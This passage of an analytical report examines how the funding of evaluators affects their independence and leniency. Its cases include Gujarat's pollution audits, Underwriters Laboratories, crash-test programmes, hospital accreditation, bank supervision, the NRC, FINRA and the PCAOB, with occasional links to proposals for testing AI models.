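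According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment, Gujarat's pollution board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, and academic auditors recheck their work. The plants still pay, but the fee is fixed. If audits under this scheme are as accurate as those in the experiment, that would suggest that who chooses the assessor and sets the price matters more than who pays. This is still a guess, because J-PAL gives no figures for accuracy since the change.

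India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties. A firm that can commission its own audit may still shop for a favorable one, depending on which audits regulators accept. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, adds that officials can override an auditor's findings and that nobody has to publish the reports.

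These remedies, which some proposals for testing AI models now copy, have drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought perhaps $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they stress that both figures are rough. Random assignment also wastes what an assessor has learned about a client, so the researchers suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where it takes time to understand a company's books.

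### Why results gather just inside the line

In both Gujarat and the CDO market, the written standard stayed the same, but the results shifted just far enough to pass. The particle limit was still 150 milligrams, and the agency kept its AAA default standard on paper while it passed deals that fell short. Someone who read only the rules would have seen no change in the severity threshold.

A regulator can look for results clustered just inside a pass mark without taking any new measurements. But a cluster does not prove that anyone cheated. A carmaker that knows a roof must bear four times the car's weight to earn a "good" rating may build one that really does bear 4.1 times. The FDA's approvals also bunched just before its deadlines, and the approval dates were real.

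Designing products to just meet a rating threshold carries a risk even when everyone is honest. A bank with the agency's software could adjust a CDO until it barely qualified for AAA. If the agency's assumptions were slightly too optimistic, many of the CDOs that barely qualified should have failed. The same error affects fewer products when they are spread more widely instead of clustered just above the threshold.

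An independent recheck can tell an honest narrow pass from a false one, as it did in Gujarat. Requiring assessors to report the actual measurement instead of a pass-or-fail verdict would not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors already had to report measurements, and they reported numbers just below the limit.

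## What do safety laboratories and accreditors check when insurers, manufacturers or hospitals pay?

Insurer-funded laboratories began with the harms that cost insurers money, chiefly fires and car crashes, and set demanding tests for them. The largest accreditor of American hospitals, which the hospitals pay, missed most of the serious problems that state inspectors found in the same hospitals. The payer was probably part of the reason in both cases, but this evidence shows the payer's effect less clearly than the Gujarat experiment does.

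### Fire insurers set up a laboratory

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of new electrical wiring ran through buildings faced with jute and plaster. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, and agreed to cover the fair partly because of his inspections. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, Merrill then opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with backing from fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes how the laboratory started in 1894 with two employees and $350 of equipment and grew into Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

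UL's first report was on a type of asbestos paper. Merrill found that it was fireproof but no use as an electrical insulator. Over the following decades, UL and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved many lives by resisting fire, according to the authorised history, but it later killed people who had inhaled its dust.

Fire insurers paid when a building burned down, and their policies did not cover lung disease among builders. That may be why UL tested asbestos for fire safety but not for harm to health. Ignorance is the better explanation for the early years, though, because doctors knew almost nothing about asbestos disease in 1894. Ignorance explains less after 1931, when Britain began to regulate asbestos dust in factories.

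UL's early work mostly concerned fire. Its first written standard, in 1903, was for tin-clad fire doors, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*, and it also tested sprinklers, hoses and acetylene equipment. By 1923 it had councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, on fire, electricity, accidents, cars and burglary. Its engineers dropped heated safes and crashed car bumpers to test them. Insurers could sell policies against almost all of these risks.

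UL seems to have started testing for less visible hazards later. In 1977 it still had a separate mark for products that it had checked only for certain hazards, such as fire and electric shock, and not for others, such as radiation. By 2016 it was testing 3D printers for their chemical effects on users.

The link between this order and the insurers' money is an inference. A laboratory funded by taxpayers would probably have started with fire too, because a single theatre fire in Chicago killed 602 people in 1903 and fire destroyed nearly $500 million of American property in 1921.

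### Manufacturers take over the bill

UL's 1901 charter let it contract with manufacturers and recommend their products to insurers, so it served both from early on. According to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, paid for a fireproof headquarters in 1903. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the Board and came to rely on manufacturers' fees. The Board feared being drawn into lawsuits over UL's verdicts, and UL's founder, William Merrill, wanted to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

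UL charged manufacturers whether their products passed or failed, and about half of the products failed at the time. It therefore had less reason to be lenient than the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model, which earn a fee only for a good rating. UL still had some reason to be lenient, because approved products brought in repeat inspections and rejected ones did not.

Manufacturers also had few alternatives to UL. The authorised history calls UL's position before the 1970s a "quasi-monopoly", and UL had no sales force until the late 1980s. Because manufacturers had little chance to shop around for an assessor, their money probably did less damage than it did in Gujarat. However, the evidence that UL stayed strict comes mostly from its own history, which is not a neutral source.

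Manufacturers could still influence how much proof UL needed before it tightened a standard. Baron Whitaker, UL's president in the early 1970s, said manufacturers invariably resisted tougher requirements unless accident records showed that a product's design had caused injuries. He called such records the "missing link". It was therefore hard to add a hazard to a standard when nobody was recording the injuries it caused.

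Pressure from Congress seems to have changed UL more than any shift in its funding did. In 1967 Congress set up a commission to investigate the safety of household products, and UL's leaders feared that a federal agency might replace them. The next year UL limited any one interest group to a third of the seats on its board. In 1969 it held the first meeting of a consumer council, and it increased follow-up visits to factories from one a year to four.

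UL also helped to decide whether the government should regulate. In the 1970s the new Consumer Product Safety Commission asked outside groups to draft a compulsory safety standard for televisions, and UL won the job. Its engineers spent 7,000 hours on the work and concluded that televisions were reasonably safe and needed no compulsory standard. That conclusion may well have been right, but it also suited television makers, who paid UL's fees, and UL itself, whose business was voluntary certification.

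UL's near-monopoly ended in 1988, when the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began to recognise other laboratories to certify equipment. Today a commercial company, UL Solutions, sells testing and certification, while two non-profits do research and write standards. The non-profit side kept control of the company when it sold shares to the public in 2024. The research arm can choose its own subjects, so it could look for harms that no client will pay to find. UL had already set up a research division in 1937 to study problems "of general, rather than proprietary interests".

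### Who added which crash test

The insurer-funded IIHS and NHTSA's taxpayer-funded ratings programme offer the closest comparison, since they test the same cars for the same buyers. The table gives the year each began to rate or list cars on a given point, using model years for NHTSA.

| What is rated | Government | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash, full width of the car | 1979 | Never |
| Front crash, moderate overlap | Never | 1995 |
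| Side crash | 1997 | 2003 |
| Rollover | 2001, how easily the car tips | 2009, strength of the roof |
| Systems that warn or brake before a crash | 2011 | 2013 |
| Front crash, small overlap | Never | 2012 |
| Headlights | Never | 2016 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Planned for 2027 | 2019 |

The government tested cars for front crashes, side crashes and rollover before the insurer-funded IIHS did, but IIHS has been quicker to add new tests once most cars pass the old ones. That could be because insurers fund it, but it could equally be because it doesn't have to hold public comment periods.

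By 2012 virtually every car had a good rating in IIHS's moderate overlap test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* cites an IIHS study which found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were small overlap crashes. These crashes miss the main crush zone in the middle of the car's front.

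In the new test, 25% of the car's front hit a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Claims Journal reported that only 3 of the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among the four rated "poor".

IIHS later found that drivers of cars with a good rating in this test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Some of that difference may exist because well-rated cars are safer in other ways. Jalopnik's *Previously Unseen Videos Show Shocking Carnage In Early Development* reports that David Zuby, a senior IIHS engineer, expects each future test to save fewer lives because the current ones already cover the main kinds of crash.

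### What insurers' claims show

IIHS's sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects insurers' claims for each model of car. The claims cover thefts, repair costs and many minor crashes that the police never record. For years IIHS also ran low-speed tests of how much it cost to fix a dented bumper. The government's star ratings have never covered repair costs, and a laboratory funded only to save lives would probably not have spent much on bumper tests.

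Insurance claims contain little information about how a crash happened. An insurer knows what it paid for a broken leg but may not know which part of the car hit the tree. The research behind the small overlap test, IIHS's best-known test, relied on a federal programme that sent investigators to examine a sample of crashes in detail. The test therefore depended on both insurers' money and taxpayer-funded data.

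### People outside the car

Both American programmes were slow to rate cars on pedestrian safety, even as pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. IIHS began to rate automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019. NHTSA included pedestrian safety in the package of tests that it postponed to the 2027 model year.

Funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the two programmes have different funders and the same gap. Both publish ratings for car buyers, who mainly want to know how safe they will be inside the car. This shared audience doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Euro NCAP, the European ratings programme, also serves buyers and has scored cars on pedestrian protection since 1997. Its backers include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

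IIHS's pedestrian ratings measure whether a car brakes in time, but not how badly it injures someone it hits. They leave out the height and shape of the bonnet, although IIHS's own research in 2023 found that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low vehicles with sloping fronts.

### Hospitals that pay their inspector

American hospitals must meet federal safety requirements to receive money from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. They can prove this by passing a free state inspection or by paying a private accreditor. Most choose the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare in 2002. Those hospitals received $98 billion from the programme that year.

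To check the Commission's work, the government sent state inspectors into a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the Commission's visit. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) analysed the results for 500 hospitals between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet at least one of Medicare's broad conditions, in 157 hospitals. The Commission had missed comparable problems in 123 of them, or 78%.

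| Type of serious deficiency | Found by state inspectors | Missed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including fire safety | 107 | 87 (81%) |
| Patient care | 134 | 80 (60%) |
| All | 241 | 167 (69%) |

The missed problems included some at a Texas hospital, where staff had given drugs without a doctor's order. A patient there received an unexplained double dose of narcotics in the emergency room and later died.

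The fire safety gap may have come from the method of inspection. States generally checked the fire code in a separate survey, while the Commission relied on the hospital's self-assessment, a tour of the building and whatever its surveyors happened to notice. A separate fire survey would cost more, and the hospitals would have to pay for it. GAO did not show that cost was the Commission's reason for not using one.

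The Commission objected that the state visits came later, that inspectors interpreted the rules differently, and that GAO had ignored problems that the Commission found and hospitals then fixed. Federal officials had already considered the delay, asking in each case whether the problem was likely to have existed when the Commission visited. But the state inspectors were inconsistent. Those in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their inspections, those in Florida and New York in under 10%, and those in Louisiana in none.

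The Commission also disputed how serious the fire problems were. One of its officials said its surveyors would have rated only about 30% of the fire-code differences as moderate or high risk, according to *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*. The Commission may have been right that some violations were trivial. But if we accept its figure and drop 70% of the 87 missed building problems, about 180 deficiencies remain, and the Commission still missed about 106 of them, or 59%.

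### A weak check on the accreditor

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, scored accreditors by taking the number of hospitals in which state inspectors found serious deficiencies, subtracting those in which the accreditor found comparable ones, and dividing by the number of hospitals in the sample. An accreditor that scored 20% or more faced a review that could end its authority. The Commission's score for the three years works out at (157 − 34) / 500, or about 25%.

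There were no consequences, because the Commission's authority over hospitals came directly from an act of Congress and CMS could not take it away. Congress ended this special status in 2008.

The formula was also lenient. If 15% of hospitals had serious deficiencies and an accreditor missed them all, it would score 15% and pass. GAO criticised the measure for hiding poor performance. It also found that CMS had cut its checks from 5% of the Commission's hospitals to about 1%. Public money paid for those checks, so the hospitals' fees were not the only funding problem.

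### Do patients do better in accredited hospitals?

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. The study covered about 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common illnesses and 6 kinds of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospitals' size, type and region.

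| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illness | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illness | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in readmissions for illness and in patients' ratings met the preset standard for statistical significance, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

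The Commission replied that the study compared "two radically different groups of hospitals". Porter's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* reports that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while two-thirds of the accredited ones had more. Larger hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and the Commission said the study had not adjusted for how sick patients were. It also calculated that the differences in outcomes for illness amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions among the 3 million patients in its hospitals.

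The Commission's criticism of the comparison is reasonable, because a list of a patient's other illnesses does not show how severe they are. But it cannot easily call the comparison invalid and also credit accreditation with saving 12,000 lives. Given the study's margin of error, the figure could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 24,000, and better-equipped hospitals might have had lower death rates even without accreditation.

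Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) cites a count of 170 studies, of which 135 were favourable and 4 negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found that 15 of 24 studies of patient outcomes reported benefits and none reported overall harm. Some of these studies compared accredited hospitals by how well they complied with the standards. Their results suggest that the standards measure something real, but do not show that accreditors catch the hospitals that fall short.

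Competition between accreditors does not seem to have made much difference to patients either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals that used the Joint Commission with 97 that used DNV, a newer rival that visits every year instead of every three. The two groups differed significantly on 1 of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, which is about what chance would produce with that many measures. Hospitals pay both accreditors, so the study cannot show what would happen if somebody else paid.

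### Fewer requirements and stricter conflict rules

In 2025 the Joint Commission announced that it would remove 714 requirements from its hospital programme, in addition to the 400 it cut in 2023, and make its standards free to read online. Its chief executive said it was dropping "standards whose time has passed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. The changes took effect in January 2026.

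The Joint Commission cut its building and fire safety requirements for hospitals by 48%, according to *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* from ASHE, a society of hospital engineers. GAO found the most missed problems in this category. Hospitals like a shorter list, so the cut fits the theory that an accreditor tries to please its clients. It also fits the Commission's explanation, because inspectors with fewer requirements to check may look harder at the ones that matter. A new comparison with state inspectors' findings could show which explanation is better supported.

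The Commission has expanded into areas where hospitals may want to buy something new. It now offers a certification for the use of AI in health care, which its leaders describe as suitable for both large hospital groups and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*).

In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) tightened its rules for healthcare accreditors. Some healthcare providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. MyChesCo's *CMS Tightens Oversight of Healthcare Accreditors in Final Rule* adds that officials were worried about accreditors selling advice to facilities they later inspected. Selling advice to a hospital gives an accreditor a second source of income from it, and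 the accreditor may be reluctant to fail a hospital that followed its advice.

The new rule limits this paid consulting and holds accreditors to Medicare's own standards (CMS, 2026). It also requires inspections to be unannounced, according to AAMC's *CMS Issues Final Rule on Accrediting Organization Oversight*, and ASHE says it takes effect on 16 June 2027. The Joint Commission told the government in 2019 that accreditation must be free of even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors, so the rule leaves the main conflict in place.

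### Who accredits the laboratories?

Testing laboratories have accreditors too, such as UKAS in Britain and A2LA in the United States. An accreditor's assessors visit the laboratory, examine its instruments, staff training and records, and watch some tests. They usually work from the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory pays for the assessors' time, plus an annual fee.

An accreditor's income therefore grows when it signs up more laboratories or when a laboratory adds test methods to its certificate, and it loses the annual fee if it withdraws a certificate. This gives an accreditor the same reason for leniency as any assessor whose client can leave, though the effect is inferred from the fees and nobody seems to have measured it with rechecks like those in Gujarat. The European Union removed part of this incentive in 2008 by limiting each member country to one national accreditation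 body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other member countries. In the United States, laboratories can choose among several accreditors.

The larger limit of accreditation is that it does not check whether a laboratory tests for the right risks. An accreditor confirms only that the laboratory performs its chosen tests properly. A laboratory can be accredited to measure how fast a sofa burns without ever checking how the flame retardants affect the people who sit on it. Adding that test would bring the accreditor a little more income, but only if one of the laboratory's clients wanted to pay for it.

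### Harms that never become claims

Insurers have a reason to care about a harm only if it leads to claims soon enough to matter. American insurers eventually paid tens of billions of dollars for asbestos disease, but the disease can take decades to appear, and asbestos was already in buildings by the time the claims arrived.

Policy limits also make severe harms look smaller than they are. Many American states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of cover for each person they injure. Under such a policy, a pedestrian's death may cost the insurer no more than a badly broken leg, so an insurer that looked only at its own costs would put too little effort into preventing deaths. The same objection applies to proposals for insurers to pay for audits of AI systems, whose worst harms could exceed any policy limit.

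IIHS has avoided some of this. Its members fund the institute as a whole rather than particular tests, so its engineers are free to study deaths as well as costs. They developed the small overlap test after asking why people were still dying in cars that had passed earlier tests, which insurance claims did not show.

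## Does a levy on a whole industry make an evaluator independent?

A levy can protect an evaluator from the firms that fund it, but that protection can easily fail if firms can choose their evaluator. American banks paid their supervisors a levy-like charge based mostly on size, but a bank that disliked its supervisor could switch to another and take its fees with it. The bodies that oversee nuclear plants, brokers and auditors face little or no such competition, but their funding has other weaknesses.

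### Why a levy should help

A firm owes a levy whether it passes or fails, so a harsh verdict should cost the evaluator nothing.

How well a levy protects an evaluator's independence depends on how the evaluator calculates it. Some evaluators fix the rate, such as a set fraction of each firm's assets, and their income varies with what the levy raises. Others fix the budget and divide it among the firms. Suppose an evaluator needs 100 a year and gets 40 from one large firm and 15 from each of four smaller ones. If the large firm leaves the industry or switches to another supervisor, an evaluator with a fixed rate loses 40% of its income. An evaluator with a fixed budget loses nothing because it raises the other four firms' bills to 25 each, though this angers them.

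### Banks could choose their supervisor

An American commercial bank can get its charter, the licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. A state banking department charters state banks and supervises them jointly with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, savings banks known as thrifts, which mostly make home loans, could have another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

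A bank's choice of charter also determines which regulator gets its fees. The OCC and most state departments get their money from fees on the banks they supervise, as the OTS did. The Federal Reserve gets its money mainly from interest on the bonds it owns, and the FDIC from insurance premiums that banks owe under any charter. A bank that changes charter can therefore take its fees away from the OCC or a state, but it still pays the FDIC.

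Defenders of letting banks choose their supervisor say it lets them escape an overbearing one and pushes agencies to drop pointless rules. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 that supervisors would compete by being lenient. For example, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, it moved because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskiest types of loan.

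### One bank that paid an eighth of the budget

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) set its fees by each thrift's size, condition and complexity, according to the Senate investigation's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agency's largest payer, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets and paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, which was 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The OTS oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009, so Washington Mutual paid roughly a hundred times as much as the average one.

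The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Year after year its examiners criticised the bank's checks on borrowers, and the bank promised to improve. According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), the bank kept a rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 until February 2008, and the OTS took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008, 18 days before it closed the bank.

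In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported that Levin, who chaired the investigation, told reporters the fees were a "clear conflict of interest". In his opening statement, however, he said only that the fees "may be" part of the reason the agency held back.

That caution seems right. The examiner in charge at Washington Mutual wrote in 2005 that it was hard to do more than nag a bank that was not losing money, although the agency's handbook stated that examiners need not wait for losses. Many people shared the belief that a profitable bank was sound. The fee formula even gave the OTS a financial reason to downgrade Washington Mutual, because thrifts in worse condition paid higher fees. The OTS would have collected more after a downgrade as long as the bank stayed under its supervision.

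The FDIC is a useful comparison because the bank could not escape its premiums by changing charter. The FDIC asked the OTS to lower the bank's rating, but the OTS resisted and denied the FDIC's examiner access to the bank's data. After more than a month of argument, the FDIC independently downgraded the bank on 18 September 2008, and the OTS followed the same day. But the FDIC also had more to lose, because its insurance fund held about $45 billion and the bank's failure might have emptied it. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank, which spared the fund.

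Washington Mutual's case mostly concerns the severity threshold, because examiners recorded the problems but their superiors did not act on them. Risk coverage also failed in one respect. The OTS let the bank make dangerous loans partly because the bank planned to sell them, and it did not treat harm to the buyers as its concern. This may be because the buyers paid the OTS nothing, but it may also be because the agency's legal task was to keep thrifts sound.

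### Do supervisors go easier on banks that pay more?

One bank cannot show a general pattern, and large banks differ from small ones in too many ways for a simple comparison. Fee schedules offer a way around this. The OCC's has brackets, like an income tax, and the charge on each extra dollar of assets drops at set sizes. Suppose a bank pays $150 per million dollars of assets up to $1 billion, and $120 per million above that. Growing from $900 million to $1 billion adds $15,000 to its fee, while growing by another $100 million adds only $12,000. If supervisors are more lenient towards banks that pay more, leniency should also grow more slowly with size beyond $1 billion, where the schedule has what economists call a kink. Nothing else about a bank should change abruptly at the kink, unless another rule starts at the same size.

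In the working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) used small changes in fees among banks of similar size. They concluded that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid higher fees, and that those banks borrowed more and held riskier assets. Comparing banks of similar size deals with the objection that big banks are simply different, but small changes in fees provide little evidence about a payer as dominant as Washington Mutual.

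A compulsory fee may bias supervision even if no bank threatens to leave, because a supervisor concerned about its budget values the income from a growing bank.

### Two examiners for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), the strongest study of leniency in bank supervision, compares examiners with different sources of funding. It uses a rule that followed a 1994 law. To spare state banks two inspections a year, federal and state examiners began to take turns, with an inspection every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones. Because the schedule determined which examiner came, a federal examiner was no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

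Both kinds of examiner use the same 1 to 5 scale and grade the same six areas, such as capital, management and liquidity. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners were the harsher of the two:

| Rating changes at banks with alternating examiners | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

A typical bank's rating slipped after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the grade that leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

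These figures alone cannot show whether federal examiners were too strict or state examiners too lenient, but what later happened to the banks suggests the state examiners were too lenient. A bank was more likely to end up in severe trouble if its federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap, which is fairly large but not unusual, went with a 40% higher chance of severe trouble. Lending grew no more slowly after federal visits than after state ones, so the stricter ratings did not visibly reduce credit, at least in the short run.

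The tougher examiners were also the ones whose funding did not depend on the bank's charter, but Agarwal and colleagues explain the gap differently. They found that state examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. In an early draft, they attributed some of the leniency to regulatory capture. In the later version, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) likewise suggest that capture may not play a large role in the United States or Europe.

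Fees could still help explain the unemployment result. In a recession, a state department that closes a struggling bank hurts local borrowers and also loses a payer, and the study's main comparison does not separate these two motives for keeping the bank open. The staff shortage is a simpler funding problem, because a levy that no payer can threaten will still produce weak supervision if it is too small. Rezende (2011), in *How Do Joint Supervisors Examine Financial Institutions?*, found signs that federal supervisors arrange joint examinations to help states with smaller budgets and more banks to cover.

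State supervisors disputed the findings. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent formal comments on the draft, and some state officials complained that two of its four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, whose examiners the study portrayed favorably. That affiliation is a fair reason for care, but the results rest on ratings that both state and federal examiners issued on a fixed schedule. The rotation covered only banks already rated 1 or 2, so the study describes how supervisors treat banks that look healthy.

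After the crisis Congress abolished the OTS and moved most of its work to the OCC. Banks can still choose between a national and a state charter.

### Reactor owners and the cost of new designs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no competitor, because every commercial reactor in the United States needs its licence and operators cannot move a reactor abroad to find a more lenient regulator.

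In 1990 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover about 100% of its budget from the firms it licenses. Plant owners complained that they were paying for work that didn't benefit them, such as help for foreign regulators, and Congress lowered the share in steps to 90% by 2005. An operating reactor owes an annual fee of a little over $5 million, plus hourly charges for inspections and licensing. Congress still approves the total, so the commission cannot raise its income by charging more.

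This arrangement gives the NRC little financial reason to be lenient with a plant. If it orders a reactor to stop for six months, the annual fee still arrives, and if the reactor closes for good, the others make up most of the difference. Even so, in late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to check for cracks, then let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. A regulator can therefore be swayed by a firm's finances even when its own income doesn't depend on them.

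The formula did more to shape which work the commission could easily do. The commission's rules and its staff's experience mostly concerned reactors cooled with ordinary water. A company whose reactor was cooled by gas or molten salt had to pay by the hour while the staff learned about the design. At about $300 an hour, a review that takes 100,000 hours costs about $30 million. The first applicant pays for knowledge that later applicants get for less, so companies have a reason to wait for another to apply first.

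The commission had no applicant to bill for writing general rules for new designs, so it added the cost to the annual fees of existing plants, whose owners had little reason to pay for rules that would help future competitors. From 2017 Congress set aside a few million dollars a year of public money for this work. Cheap natural gas, flat demand for electricity and the cost of building reactors kept most new designs from reaching the commission, and would have done so whoever paid for the review.

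The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 replaced the 90% rule. The commission now recovers about all of its budget through fees, except for listed activities such as preparing for advanced reactors, which taxpayers fund. The law also capped the annual fee for operating reactors and limited the commission's overheads. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate for companies with advanced designs to less than half the usual rate from October 2025. It also authorised prizes to refund the fees of the first successful applicants, and required the commission to revise its mission statement so that its work does not needlessly limit the use of nuclear energy.

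Public money for general preparation fills a gap in risk coverage, since somebody has to work out how a molten-salt reactor can fail before anyone applies to build one. An executive order of May 2025 is harder to defend as a safety measure. It told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it can collect. If a review ran long, the commission would lose money on the extra hours, even if a cautious reviewer wanted them for another test. That would be a stronger incentive to finish on time than the FDA's goals for drug reviews.

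### Brokers who sit on their regulator's board

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in shares with the public to join. Members pay fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of brokers they employ. FINRA files fee changes with the SEC, which can suspend them. In 2024 it filed increases to phase in from 2025 to 2029.

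A firm cannot choose another self-regulator, but it can drop its broker's licence and sell only investment advice, which the SEC or a state supervises. The number of member firms fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to roughly 3,300 in 2023. Mergers and falling commissions explain much of the decline, and it is hard to say how many firms left to avoid the self-regulator's supervision.

The more obvious weakness is that the firms that pay also help govern. FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board becomes less independent than the seat count suggests. The paper raises this because Google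 DeepMind's chief executive has proposed FINRA as a model for a body to test AI.

Some of FINRA's failures have explanations other than its industry funding. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which ran through an advisory business largely outside their powers. The SEC had those powers and was funded differently, with a budget voted by Congress, but it also missed the fraud despite detailed tips.

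Recent pressure on FINRA has come more from the courts than from the firms that fund it. In November 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Conservative policy groups have proposed abolishing FINRA and moving its work to the SEC.

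### A levy that the assessed firms do not pay

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, has a cleaner funding formula. Each year it proposes a budget, and the SEC must approve both the budget and the levy that pays for it. The levy falls mainly on listed companies in proportion to their market value, and the smallest are exempt. The auditors the board inspects pay only minor fees, so it does not depend on them for funding. The fines it collects go to scholarships for accounting students, so it has no reason to fine firms for income.

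The board's inspectors do report bad results. In 2023 they found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, an evaluator afraid of the firms it inspects would be unlikely to publish a figure like that.

The board is vulnerable to the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the SEC dismiss members only for serious failings. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and in July 2025 his successor, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of a new SEC chairman. That spring the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the provision broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. The SEC then approved $362 million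 for the board in 2026, about 9% less than the year before. This cut did not require anyone who pays the levy to withdraw money. Supporters of the cuts said that the board was expensive and duplicated the SEC's work.

### When a levy protects an evaluator

| Body | Can an assessed firm leave for another evaluator? | Who pays | Who approves the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS, until 2011 | Yes, by changing charter | Thrifts, one of them 12% to 15% | The agency itself |
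| NRC | No | Reactor owners and other licensees | Congress |
| FINRA | Only by giving up brokerage | Brokers | Its own board, with industry members |
| PCAOB | No | Mainly listed companies | The SEC |

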